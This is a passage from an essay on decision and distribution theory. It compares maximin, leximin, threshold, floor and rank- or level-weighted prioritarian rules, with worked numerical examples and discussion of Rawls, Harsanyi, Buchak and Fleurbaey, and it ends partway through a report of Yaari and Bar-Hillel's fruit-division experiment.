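Even a minimum that meets both would not single out maximin. The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed securing the minimum for everyone and then maximising utility above it. Hubin compares the row (5, 6, 8) with (4, 22, 36). If 4 is enough, Hare's principle allows the second row, and a chooser who does not care about gains above 4 has no reason to object. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* similarly suggests that Rawls "needlessly invokes complex solutions to problems which have been assumed away".

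The difficulty is greater for leximin, because its later comparisons often concern outcomes above the minimum. Both rows in Hubin's other pair, (5, 6, 8) and (5, 5, 36), have a minimum of 5. With the halving values above, the 6 is worth 5.5, the 8 is worth 5.875 and the 36 is worth almost exactly 6. The first row has the higher total, 16.375 against just under 16, so adding up the values gives leximin's choice without any absolute priority. But the agreement ends when more people are involved. Raising one person from 5 to 6 adds 0.5, while cutting two others from a vast fortune to 6 removes almost 0.5 from each. Leximin favours this exchange even though it lowers the total by almost 0.5.

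If no option secures a tolerable minimum, the condition doesn't hold. Suppose a chooser needs at least 50 and must take either (0, 60) or (1, 40). Maximin and leximin select (1, 40), which falls short in both states, even though only (0, 60) might give him what he needs. His intense concern for reaching 50 is therefore a reason to risk (0, 60).

The earlier options X, with outcomes (0, 10, 60, 100), and Y, with outcomes (0, 11, 15, 30), are a case of this kind, since both can end at 0. We can count the states in which each reaches the minimum, for different levels of that minimum:

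| Tolerable minimum | States in which X reaches it | States in which Y reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 |

Y does better than X at securing the minimum only if the minimum lies above 10 and no higher than 11. In that case, the one-point gain isn't slight, because it is the difference between an intolerable outcome and a tolerable one. If the minimum lies anywhere else, X does as well as Y or better, but leximin still selects Y.

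Rawls's remaining condition, that the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes, is most persuasive against a society that simply maximises average utility, since such a society might deny some people their basic liberties to benefit the rest. But in a preface dated 1990, Rawls said he would now present the argument as two comparisons. The first sets his principles against average utility. The second sets them against a mixed view that keeps equal liberty and fair equality of opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility. Nobody can lose their liberties under the mixed view, so its worst outcomes are much less terrible. Rawls still defended the difference principle in the second comparison, but he conceded that the case for it is "less evident". The hypersensitivity objection is directed at the difference principle, which is the part of his theory that the threat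 of intolerable outcomes supports least.

### Institutions and single decisions

Rawls offered a different defence in response to Harsanyi's example of the doctor and his two patients. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls the maximin criterion for distributing goods and the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things", and sets out to defend the first without using the second. In the same article, which Harsanyi quotes in a postscript to his own, Rawls writes that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", not meant for small-scale situations such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students.

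*A Theory of Justice* gives a reason for the restriction. Rawls distinguishes dividing a given stock of goods among known individuals from designing the rules under which people produce goods and acquire claims to them. A doctor with two patients and one dose of antibiotic faces the first kind of problem, because the patients did not produce the drug and neither has a prior claim to it. Rawls's principles address the second kind. He thinks there is no answer to the abstract question of whether one way of dividing a stock of goods among particular people is better than another. He holds that a just system of rules makes the results just, so there is no need to assess each transfer separately.

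Harsanyi called the restriction "a singularly inept defense" and replied that his examples have nothing to do with scale. The single doctor can be replaced by a country that must decide whether scarce medical staff should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. In any major country, that choice would affect several hundred thousand people. The example about education can be enlarged in the same way. Harsanyi also asked whether different moral principles apply above a certain number of people and, if so, what could determine that number.

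This is a good answer to a restriction based on size, but a weaker answer to one based on the difference between rules and single allocations. A defender of Rawls can say that the difference principle applies to a society's main institutions taken together, judged by the lifetime prospects they offer representative members of each class, and need not decide every item in the health budget. But a rule that gives the sickest patients absolute priority is part of those institutions and affects people's prospects. If such a rule slightly improved the prospects of the worst-off class and greatly worsened everyone else's, the difference principle would still require it.

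In the same preface, Rawls describes primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens and as "normal and fully cooperating members of society". Harsanyi's severely disabled patient may fall outside this description if the disability prevents such cooperation. The theory would then not require spending vast sums on a tiny improvement for the patient, but only because it does not cover someone who may be among the worst off.

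Rawls defends maximin as a standard for the institutions that shape people's lives, and says explicitly that it is not a general rule for choices under uncertainty. For someone making such a choice, this restriction removes more support for leximin than it provides. A decision can affect an entire country without being a choice of its basic institutions, and someone who applies leximin to it needs an argument other than Rawls's.

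Harsanyi thinks maximin can be useful as an approximation. Suppose a study based on maximin finds that the tax rate on the highest incomes should be 50 per cent, because a higher rate would discourage so much work that even the poor would lose. A utilitarian can infer that the rate should be no more than 50 per cent, and probably a little less. The study needs few detailed comparisons of different people's utilities. Harsanyi considers this an important advantage, but he adds that a basic moral principle must be exactly right.

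### What follows from order alone

The advantage that Harsanyi grants to maximin leads to a more general defence. If a chooser can only rank outcomes, he cannot call the difference between two of them slight or enormous, so the objection cannot be stated.

Economists usually measure amounts of utility through a person's preferences among lotteries with known probabilities. Maskin finds it "a bit odd" to require preferences to obey probabilistic axioms in a theory that rejects the use of probabilities, so he drops that assumption and works without amounts. He then derives leximin from the requirements described earlier, including that only the order of the outcomes may matter and the mild pessimism that rules out leximin's mirror image. These requirements do not include continuity, which leximin violates.

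A case with two states shows how the requirement about order leads to absolute priority. The choice is between a wide option, (0, 10), and a narrow one, (4, 6). Because only the order of outcomes counts, all pairs in which both outcomes of one option lie between those of the other must be ranked the same way. The two options cannot be equally good. If they were, (5, 7) would also be exactly as good as (0, 10), because its outcomes lie between 0 and 10 too. Then (4, 6) and (5, 7) would be equally good, which is impossible because (5, 7) is better in both states. So either the wide option is always better or the narrow one always is, and if caution favours the narrow option in a single case, it must be better in every case.

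The same reasoning applies to the table in which Rawls compares (0, n) with (1/n, 1). At n = 2 the outcomes in order are 0, ½, 1 and 2. At n = 1,000 they are 0, 0.001, 1 and 1,000. Each option's outcomes have the same ranks in both cases, so a chooser who considers only this order and takes the cautious option at n = 2 must also take it at n = 1,000. Rawls thought this choice irrational beyond some point, a judgement he could reach only by considering the amounts.

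The requirement that only order matters does not decide between leximin and maximin. Maskin proves that maximin is the only rule that meets a different list of requirements, which also includes this one. The list adds continuity and the requirement that splitting a state in two never changes a choice. It drops the requirement that states where the options do equally well have no effect, and its dominance requirement applies only when one option is better in every state. The case for leximin over maximin therefore depends on how much one minds maximin's indifference between (0, 0) and (0, 100).

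The theorem also fails if there are too few levels of outcome. Maskin notes that with only three levels, rules other than leximin can meet all the requirements on the first list. One such rule scores a bad outcome 0, a fair one 4 and a good one 7, and adds up the scores over the states. Two fair outcomes beat one bad and one good, by 8 to 7, so the rule is cautious. But one bad and two good outcomes beat three fair ones, by 14 to 12, and leximin ranks them the other way. This matters in practice because an organisation that cannot measure outcomes precisely is likely to sort them into a few broad grades. Maskin can restore leximin by adding a limited requirement about splitting states. The scoring rule violates it, because splitting the state with the good outcome in two turns the first comparison into the second and reverses the choice.

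The strength of the defence therefore depends on whether the chooser really lacks information about amounts. A chooser can have this information without knowing which state will occur. A person may have no idea how likely a flood is and still know that losing a house is much worse than losing a carpet. He can show this by saying whether he would rather lose the carpet for certain or toss a coin between losing nothing and losing the house. He does not need to estimate the chance of a flood, because the coin's probability is known. Harsanyi's examples need no more precision than this. He acknowledges in a footnote that they presuppose comparisons of different people's utilities, but only "in a rough and ready sense".

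Cardinal information is more plausibly missing when several people must agree on the comparison, or when the outcomes are of very different kinds. A committee might agree that a lost language is worse than a lost building but have no idea by how much. If every comparison in a choice is like this, a rule that depends on amounts cannot be applied. The committee could still avoid leximin by leaving some options unranked, since Maskin's argument requires a complete ordering. But if the committee can say, even roughly, that one difference is larger than another, it must discard that knowledge to meet the requirement that only order matters.

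Someone who uses this defence must give up part of Rawls's. A chooser who "cares very little" for gains above the minimum makes a cardinal judgement by comparing the size of those gains with the size of a loss below it. Anyone who thinks such judgements are meaningless cannot use them to show that the losses under maximin are minor.

### Any finite price for the worst-off

Strict prioritarianism ranks populations by leximin, using each person's level of well-being. It therefore puts the smallest improvement for the unhappiest person ahead of any improvement for someone happier. Its current defenders accept this implication, which critics find absurd, and regard it as a merit. They argue that pleasure and pain belong to individuals, so one person's happiness cannot cancel another's suffering. They also argue that if a finite amount of benefit to others could justify making the worst-off person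 worse off, then another such amount could justify a further loss, and the sacrifices would never have to stop.

The argument is partly right. With moderate caution, a = 1, Arrow's formula prefers whichever distribution has the smaller sum of 1/U, where U is each person's utility. If two people both start at 10, this rule lets the first fall to 6 when the second rises above 30, and to 5.1 when the second rises above 255. It never lets the first fall to 5, because the second person's gains, however large, reduce the sum by less than 1/10. So a finite exchange rate at each step does not always permit unlimited sacrifice in total. But the first person can fall further when more people gain, almost to 1 with nine others who also start at 10, and almost to 0.1 with 99. With enough beneficiaries, the worst-off person can lose nearly everything, as the strict prioritarian fears.

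Leximin permits a series of sacrifices in the other direction. Suppose one person is at 1 and a thousand others are at 100. A policy raises the first person by a thousandth of a point and reduces one of the others to 2.1. Leximin ranks this as an improvement, since the worst outcome is better. It ranks each of the next 999 such policies the same way, though each reduces another person to 2.1. At the end the first person is at 2, everyone else is at 2.1, and the average has fallen from 99.9 to 2.1. Each of the thousand others has lost 97.9 points for a gain that the first person could not have noticed.

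Strict prioritarians need a reason to mind the first series more than the second. Chung observes that people complain about sacrificing some for others when the worst-off lose, but not when the better-off forgo benefits to help them. Rawls justified this asymmetry by reciprocity. He argued that the better-off depend on everyone's cooperation and can regard themselves as already compensated by advantages to which nobody had a prior claim. This is a good reason for the better-off to accept less than they might have had, but it does not explain why they should give up almost everything so that the worst-off gain a thousandth of a point. It also does not apply to people who are better off only because they are healthy.

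Rawls also appealed to Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends and not merely as means. On Rawls's view, a society that gives A priority over B because A would benefit more treats B as a means. Harsanyi thought this applied the principle too broadly, because refusing B a resource he has no right to does not use him. He added that if it did, giving B's trivial need priority over A's important one would treat A as a means even more clearly.

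Defenders of strict prioritarianism are also motivated by comparisons between populations of different sizes. If we simply add up well-being, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Leximin avoids it by favouring the flourishing population, because its worst-off member is better off. But leximin also ranks (1, 10) above (1, 2, 10), which implies that adding a person with a life worth living can make things worse.

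None of this transfers easily to a single person facing uncertain states, since nobody else receives the gains. Small risks do add up, and someone who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of death every day for 30 years has about a 1.1 per cent chance of dying from it. But he also receives the benefit on nearly 11,000 days, and he can judge whether the total benefit justifies the total risk. Leximin rules out taking the risk even on the first day if avoiding it would remove even one state in which he dies, however large the benefit.

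## The middle position of thresholds, floors and finite priority

Most critics of leximin want to give bad outcomes special weight without letting a thousandth of a point at a low rank outweigh everything above it. They can keep leximin's order of comparison but disregard small differences, limit the special weight to outcomes below some minimum, or give worse outcomes finite priority, which means extra but limited weight. Each of these rules can avoid choosing Y over X in the running example, but each has its own drawback.

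### Treating small differences as ties

Leximin moves up a rank only when two outcomes are exactly tied, but a threshold rule moves up whenever they differ by no more than a fixed amount. With a threshold of 1, the 10 and 11 in the earlier options X (0, 10, 60, 100) and Y (0, 11, 15, 30) count as a tie, so the rule compares 60 with 15 and selects X.

The trouble starts with a third option:

| Option | Worst | Best |
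|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 10 |

A beats B, because their worst outcomes count as a tie and 30 exceeds 20. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, because 2 exceeds 0 by more than the threshold. So whichever option the chooser takes, the rule ranks another above it. Leximin avoids this problem by ranking C first, then B, then A.

A trader could exploit this. If the chooser holds A, the trader can offer to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, each time for a fee of 1 that comes out of the better outcome. The rule favours each swap even after the fee, so the chooser accepts all three and ends with (0, 27) instead of (0, 30).

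The same thing can happen without a trader. An organisation that holds (10, 20) might accept a change to (9, 30), then one to (8, 40), and so on down to (0, 120). Every step is acceptable under the rule because it lowers the worst outcome by only 1. But when the first and last plans are compared directly, the rule ranks the first higher.

A chooser could instead consider all the options at once. He finds the highest worst outcome on offer, discards every option whose worst outcome falls more than 1 short of it, and repeats the process at the next rank with the remaining options. From A, B and C he discards A, then takes B because 20 exceeds 10. If C is unavailable, he takes A. The presence of C therefore determines whether he takes A or B, even though he never takes C. This violates the condition that an option permissible in a large set must stay permissible in any smaller set that contains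 it. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne discuss this condition in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. Two of them find it plausible and the third rejects it.

Psychologists call rules of this form lexicographic semiorders. A person using such a rule compares gambles on one attribute, such as the chance of winning, and turns to the next, such as the size of the prize, only if the first difference is too small to matter. The threshold rule does the same with ranks in place of attributes. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that under certain experimental conditions people's preferences form cycles in consistent and predictable ways. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, report that researchers continued to dispute this result because Tversky's statistics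 did not allow for participants having different true preference orders. How often people actually choose in cycles is therefore an open question, but the cycle in the table follows from the rule itself.

### Rounding outcomes into bands

The cycle arises because closeness does not carry over from one pair to the next. 0 is close to 1, and 1 is close to 2, but 0 is not close to 2. Fixed bands avoid this problem, because two outcomes that each share a band with a third also share a band with each other. Suppose band 0 covers outcomes from 0 up to but not including 5, band 1 covers those from 5 up to but not including 10, and so on. We then apply leximin to the band numbers and break remaining ties by the average. A, B and C all have their worst outcome in band 0, so the rule ranks them A, B, C by their better outcomes, with no cycle. It also selects X over Y, since 10 and 11 both fall in band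 2.

But we could equally have drawn the edges at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Then 10 and 11 fall in different bands, and the rule selects Y, although nobody's estimate of any outcome has changed. If we place the edges at random, a gap of 1 point crosses an edge a fifth of the time when bands are 5 wide, and a twentieth of the time when they are 20 wide. But with bands 20 wide, the rule can ignore a difference as large as that between 0 and 19. Bands of any width make the rule ignore relatively large differences inside a band and give absolute priority to even the smallest difference across an edge. This is easier to accept if the edges mark real breaks, such as the one between a patient living and dying.

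Banding can also penalise an improvement in the worst outcome. If two people are at 6 and 11, with band edges at every multiple of 10, moving 2 points from the better-off to the worse-off leaves them at 8 and 9. The gap is smaller and the worst-off person has gained, but two people are now below 10 instead of one, so the banded rule counts the transfer as a loss. Leximin and maximin both count it as a gain. The Pigou–Dalton principle requires transfers that narrow the gap in this way to count as improvements. In a note, Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule with evenly spaced bands that fails this requirement but meets all their others.

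### Securing a floor

A floor rule sets a single minimum, discards every option that could end below it, and selects the option with the highest average from the rest. Hare's proposal to secure a minimum for everyone and then maximise utility has this form, and many participants in experiments on distribution favour something similar. The rule handles Hubin's two rows, (5, 6, 8) and (5, 5, 36), well. If the floor is 5, both pass, and the rule selects the second because its average is 15.3 rather than 6.3, so a one-point gain in the middle no longer outweighs a 28-point loss at the top.

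Near the floor, a floor rule is still sensitive to small differences. If the floor is 50, the rule selects (50, 51) over (49.9, 200), although the averages are 50.5 and about 125. Raising the 49.9 to 50 reverses the choice. Leximin also selects (50, 51) over (49.9, 200), but it is this sensitive at every level, whereas the floor rule is this sensitive only at 50. A chooser has a reason to accept this sensitivity if they can say what happens to people below 50, but not if they chose 50 because it is a round number.

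When no option reaches the floor, the rule as stated discards everything. This happens with X and Y at any floor above 0, so the chooser needs a further instruction, and the choice depends on which one he adopts:

| Instruction if no option secures the floor | Choice between X and Y |
|---|---|
| Maximise the average | X |
| Follow leximin | Y |
| Apply leximin only to outcomes below the floor | Y if the floor is above 10, otherwise X |
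| Minimise the total shortfall below the floor | Y if the floor is above 10 and below 16, otherwise X |
| Reach the floor in as many states as possible | Y if the floor is above 10 and no higher than 11, otherwise X |

In the last three rows, the average breaks any ties. The best available choice therefore depends on where to put the floor and what to do below it, and the floor rule does not specify either.

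Fleurbaey and colleagues examine a more careful version of the shortfall rule for societies. They measure how far each person falls below a poverty line, giving each point more weight the poorer the person is, and rank distributions by the total shortfall. They consider gains above the line only if the totals are equal. This rule has no cycles and respects the Pigou–Dalton principle. Enough large gains below the line can outweigh one person's smaller loss there.

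Like leximin, however, the rule gives up any amount above the line for a small gain below it. With a floor of 12 and a simple count of points, X's shortfalls are 12 and 2, and Y's are 12 and 1. The rule selects Y to save one point of shortfall, however good X's best outcome is. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a society in which a person slightly below the line gains a tiny amount while everyone else drops from far above the line to exactly on it. The rule counts this as an improvement, a view they acknowledge is controversial.

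### Weights that depend on rank

A chooser can keep the exchange rate finite at every level by multiplying each outcome by a weight that depends on its rank and adding up the results. Equal weights give the simple total. Heavier weights for lower ranks give those ranks priority, but a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh that priority.

Y is 1 point ahead of X at the second rank, 45 behind at the third and 70 behind at the top. If w₂, w₃ and w₄ are the weights of those ranks, Y wins only if

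w₂ > 45w₃ + 70w₄.

Suppose that each rank weighs r times as much as the next one up. Y then wins only if r² > 45r + 70, so r must exceed about 46.5. At that ratio, the worst outcome weighs about 100,000 times as much as the best. X wins by 260 to 104 when r = 2 and by 1,700 to 1,280 when r = 10.

Unlike leximin, this rule is continuous in payoffs, so a tiny change can reverse the choice only when the two options are almost equally good by the rule's measure.

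Its weakness is that the weights depend on the number of ranks. Fleurbaey and colleagues compare (5, 5) with (3, 10) when r = 2. The first scores 15 and the second 16. Duplicating every person gives (5, 5, 5, 5) and (3, 3, 10, 10), which score 75 and 66, so the ranking reverses. For a chooser facing states, duplication means splitting every state in two, which changes nothing that matters. Leximin's ranking can change when an analyst splits a single state, but unlike the ranking under these weights, it stays the same when he splits all of them equally.

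Buchak avoids this by attaching weights to proportions instead of places in a list. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) describes a person with a dull, secure job worth 4 who could join a start-up. The start-up is worth 1 if it fails (probability 0.2), 4 if it does moderately well (0.5), 6 if it does very well (0.29) and 7 if it is an amazing success (0.01). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the secure job's.

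We can arrive at the same figure by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvements. The person is certain of 1, has an 80 per cent chance of 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of a further 2 and a 1 per cent chance of a final 1. Buchak lets a cautious person discount each improvement by more than its probability implies. If he squares the probabilities, the improvements count at 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001:

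1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1001.

He therefore keeps the secure job. Maximin is the limiting case, in which an improvement counts for nothing unless it is certain.

The same calculation ranks societies when the percentages are shares of the population. Buchak calls the resulting view relative prioritarianism. It gives more weight to the interests of the relatively worse off, but some weight to everyone's. Like Harsanyi, she assumes that people choosing principles for their society give themselves an equal chance of being anyone. She adds that unless we know a person's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She concludes that people in the original position would choose relative prioritarianism.

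If each of the four states in the running example has a probability of a quarter and we square the probabilities, X scores 20.6 and Y scores 8.1. Y wins only if the chooser raises the probabilities to a power above about 9.4 instead of 2. An improvement that has an even chance of happening would then count about one seven-hundredth as much as a certain one. Few people would call that the most cautious reasonable attitude, so Buchak's rule very probably favours X.

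Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues against the assumption of equal chances. To apply it to Rawls's question about the basic institutions of society, people in the original position would have to know how many of them would end up in each social class under each principle they consider. Weithman thinks it implausible that they could know this for every principle. Buchak had argued in a 2023 article that such knowledge would not make them partial. Weithman replies that impartiality is not enough, because fundamental principles of justice must reflect more demanding moral ideals, which rule out giving people this information. He accepts that Buchak's view may suit other questions of distribution.

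This objection does not affect the arithmetic of rank weights, but a similar one applies to a single chooser. Buchak's rule requires probabilities, and a chooser under ignorance has none. If he treats all the listed states as equally likely, the verdict again depends on the list, because splitting only one state gives it a larger share of the probability.

### Weights that depend on level

Another form of finite priority ignores rank and makes each extra point count for less the better the outcome already is. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism when it concerns people's well-being. One example is the score

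S = −Σ exp(−a × outcome),

where a larger a represents a stronger priority for bad outcomes. With a = 0.1, X wins easily. Y wins once a exceeds about 0.283.

At that value, each point is worth about a quarter less than the one before it. The step from 10 to 11 adds about 0.0145 to the score. The steps from 15 to 60 and from 30 to 100 together add about the same amount, almost all of it from the first, since the second adds only about 0.0002. Raising X's two best outcomes to a million would barely change the score, because raising an outcome from 15, however far, adds at most exp(−15a). The exchange rate for one more point is finite at every level, but gains above a given level can add only a limited total to the score. With rank weights, by contrast, a large enough gain at the top always makes X win.

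The two rules also respond differently when Y's lead at the second rank shrinks:

| Y's lead at the second rank | Y wins if each rank outweighs the next by more than | Y wins if a exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.5 | 0.283 |
| 0.1 | 452 | 0.58 |
| 0.001 | 45,000 | 1.33 |

With a fixed ratio between rank weights, losses at other ranks always outweigh a small enough lead. The same is true of the exponential score with a fixed a, but the lead may have to be extremely small. A chooser with a = 1.4 gives up 45 points at one rank and 70 at another to gain a thousandth of a point, just as leximin does, so finite priority does not guarantee moderate choices.

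The exponential score must agree with leximin whenever a is greater than ln(m)/d, where d is the gap between two options at the first rank where they differ and m is the number of outcomes each has from that rank upwards. Suppose the worse option has x at that rank and the better has x + d. None of the better option's m outcomes is below x + d, so their terms add up to at most m × exp(−a(x + d)). The worse option's corresponding terms add up to at least exp(−ax). Under this condition the worse option's total is larger, so the better option wins.

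With four outcomes in whole points, any a above ln 4, or about 1.39, reproduces leximin's ranking exactly. If the outcomes are in tenths of a point, a must be ten times as large to guarantee this. Rank weights behave similarly. The base-101 score that reproduced leximin earlier was a sum that gave each rank 101 times the weight of the next better one, which is enough for whole numbers from 0 to 100. Someone who agrees with leximin in every case he has considered may therefore hold a view with finite priority, provided none of those cases involved a very small gap. Only cases with ever smaller gaps can show that he accepts absolute priority.

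### Small preferences and large ones

A prioritarian still has to decide how much extra weight to give the worse off, and the obvious method is to consult one's judgement about simple cases. Nebel and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, show that modest judgements about small stakes can imply extreme ones about large stakes. They adapt the economist Matthew Rabin's result about expected utility and risk aversion.

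Suppose that Ann and Bob are equally well off, and that you would not take half a point from Ann to give Bob a full point, whatever level they start from. If they start at 100, the point from 100 to 101 is worth less to you than the half-point from 99.5 to 100. On a prioritarian view, gains matter less the better off someone is, so that half-point is worth at most half of the whole point from 99 to 100. The same reasoning applies at every level, so each point is worth less than half of the one before. All the points above 100, however many, are then together worth less than the point from 99 to 100. You must therefore refuse to take a single point from Ann even if Bob would gain a million.

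A milder refusal takes longer to have this effect, but it has it in the end. For each loss in the left column, suppose that you would refuse at every level to impose it on one person in order to give another person one point. Nebel and Stefánsson's figures include these:

| Loss you refuse to impose for a gain of 1 | Loss that no gain, however large, could then justify |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
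| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 75 |

Under the exponential score, siding with Y takes the caution of a chooser with a = 0.283, who refuses to impose a loss of 0.78 for a gain of 1 and refuses to impose a loss of 2.45 for any gain, however large. Anyone who adopts this score as a finite rule that agrees with leximin about X and Y must also accept the second refusal.

Prioritarians could reply that they care about small inequalities only when people are badly off. Nebel and Stefánsson then assume the preference only up to level 100. With a loss of 0.75, it still requires prioritarians to prefer everyone at 75 to half the population at 55 and the other half at 1.67 million. Prioritarians could also distrust judgements about units of well-being, which have no natural size. For the common prioritarian view that only ratios of well-being matter, Nebel and Stefánsson use percentages, and a preference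 at a single level is enough. Someone who holds this view and refuses, at some level, to make one person 0.5 per cent worse off to make another 1 per cent better off must also refuse to make half the population 2 per cent worse off, however much the other half would gain.

This argument does not work against rank weights. In a society of two, refusing to exchange a loss of 0.5 for a gain of 1 implies only that the lower rank weighs more than twice as much as the higher. Only a gain of more than 2L then justifies a loss of L, which is not extreme. But Nebel and Stefánsson have another argument for large populations. Suppose there are 10,000 people and, for each pair of neighbouring ranks, there is at least one situation in which you prefer equality to a loss of 0.9 for one and a gain of 1 for the other. Each rank then weighs at most nine-tenths as much as the rank below. Over 5,000 ranks this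 reduces the weight by a factor of about 10²²⁹. You must therefore prefer everyone being at the same level to half the population being 2 points lower and the other half more than 10²²⁹ points higher.

This argument depends on having many ranks. With four, the same preference gives the worst outcome only about 1.4 times the weight of the best. Squaring the proportions, as in Buchak's example, also avoids the extreme result. The weights are then in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on from the top down, which economists call the standard Gini weights. Nebel and Stefánsson object that neighbouring ranks then have almost the same weight except among the very best off. The eleventh-best-off person gets only 21/19 times the weight of the tenth, so the rule would let the eleventh lose 0.9 so that the tenth could gain 1.

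Nebel and Stefánsson do not claim to have refuted every such view. A prioritarian can give up the judgement about small stakes or accept the one about large stakes, but Nebel and Stefánsson find both responses unappealing. They lean towards the conclusion that if we should give priority to the worse off at all, prioritarianism is the wrong account of that priority. For someone choosing between X and Y, giving up the small-stakes judgement seems easier to accept. Hardly anyone has a firm view about whether 0.9 points for Ann matter more than 1 point for Bob, but the judgement that a life at 55 for some is acceptable for the sake of enormous benefits to others is much firmer.

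### Two tyrannies

A middle position still has to deal with large numbers of people. Any rule that adds up finitely weighted gains will let trivial gains outweigh a severe loss for the worst-off person if enough people receive them. Leximin has the opposite fault, since it rejects even a tiny loss for the worst-off person, however many others gain. *Rank-discounting and population ethics* (2017) illustrates both faults with a sequence of equally well-off generations, where the present one could make a sacrifice that benefits each later one. Prioritarianism always requires the sacrifice if there are enough later generations, and leximin never does. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden named the first fault the "tyranny of aggregation" and the second the "tyranny of non-aggregation". *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) reports a questionnaire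 study in which a majority of participants rejected both.

Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, proved that it is very hard to reject both consistently. The requirements that conflict are individually mild:

| Requirement | What it demands | A rule that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal aggregation | A small enough loss for one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough | Leximin |
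| Minimal non-aggregation | A large enough gain for the worst-off justifies a small enough loss for each of the best-off, however many they are | The average, the exponential score |
| Replication invariance | Duplicating everyone the same number of times never changes a ranking | Geometric rank weights |
| Weak Pareto | A change that benefits everyone is an improvement | The threshold rule, if each gain is below the threshold |
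| Pigou–Dalton | Moving well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their order, does not make things worse | Leximin with bands |
| Transitivity | If one option is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, the first is at least as good as the third | The threshold rule |

Fleurbaey and colleagues give an example with 500 people, 100 at 0 and 400 at 200. Suppose that raising one poor person by 3 is an improvement even if each rich person loses 1. Doing this once for each poor person leaves 100 people at 3 and 400 at 100, and every step is an improvement. Suppose also that, in a society of five, (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100), because four people gain 100 each and one loses only 3. Copying these two distributions 100 times gives the starting point and the end point of the series. By replication invariance, the starting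 point is then better than the end point, which contradicts the 100 improvements.

Anyone who keeps the other requirements must give up one of the two concerns. Fleurbaey and Tungodden show that keeping minimal non-aggregation means following maximin whenever the worst outcomes differ. This is a serious argument for absolute priority because its premise is modest: trivial gains to many people should not add up to outweigh the claim of one person in misery. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, strengthens the argument by dropping the restriction to the very poor and the very rich. He requires that for any gain to a person, there is some loss small enough to impose for its sake on any number of people who remain better off than that person. Together with equal treatment, replication invariance and a stronger form of the Pareto requirement, this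 leaves leximin as the only possible rule.

Sakamoto also shows that minimal non-aggregation conflicts with the demand that a fixed number of large gains be able to outweigh one small loss, even if replication invariance and Pigou–Dalton are dropped. Minimal non-aggregation is compatible with the demand that large gains for a sufficient share of the population be able to outweigh the loss, but only without replication invariance. The geometric weights are an early example of this compromise. With r = 2, the worst-off person always outweighs everyone else combined, so a gain for him justifies a loss of up to the same size for each of the others.

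Another way to avoid the problem is to give up a consistent ranking of options. Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon proposed comparing two options by the strongest complaint any one person has against each, and choosing the option whose strongest complaint is weaker. The number of people with weaker complaints makes no difference, and a large loss to a better-off person can still outweigh a small one to a poorer person. Fleurbaey and colleagues measure complaints by differences in the square roots of people's benefits and find a cycle like the one the threshold rule produced: (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15).

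The dilemma is less severe for a single chooser, because minimal non-aggregation loses much of its appeal. It implies that a person should not cross a street to buy a newspaper if the newspaper is worth little enough, no matter how many of the states are safe. But he would both receive the newspaper and bear the risk, and most people would cross.

To give up non-aggregation in this case, a chooser needs some idea of how likely the states are. Splitting the safe states a thousand times increases their number without making the crossing any safer, so a chooser who knows only the number of states cannot tell whether the small gains are very likely or very unlikely.

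## Whether people keep absolute priority as its cost rises

Harsanyi's case against maximin relies on readers sharing his view of what common sense requires. Rawls depends on such judgements too, because his method, reflective equilibrium, revises principles and considered judgements in the light of each other until they agree. It therefore matters to both whether people still put the worst-off person first as the losses to others grow. Researchers have asked students and others about this, mostly through problems about sharing goods, public money or income.

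### When the worst-off person gains less and less

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked respondents to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, who want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Smith should clearly have the avocados, which leaves the grapefruit to divide. Maximin gives eight to Jones and four to Smith, so that each receives 800 milligrams. Giving Jones all 12 produces the largest total, but he then receives 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600.

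Other respondents received the same problem, except that Smith got less from each fruit, 20 milligrams in the second version and 9.1 in the third. Jones still loses 100 milligrams for each grapefruit moved to Smith, but Smith now gains less. Under maximin, Jones therefore gets fewer grapefruit, four in the second version and two in the third.

| Smith's yield per fruit | Jones's loss for each milligram Smith gains | Respondents | Chose the maximin division | Gave Jones all the grapefruit |
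|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 2 mg | 163 | 82% | 2% |
| 20 mg | 5 mg | 146 | 82% | 3% |
| 9.1 mg | 11 mg | 52 | 38% | 12% |

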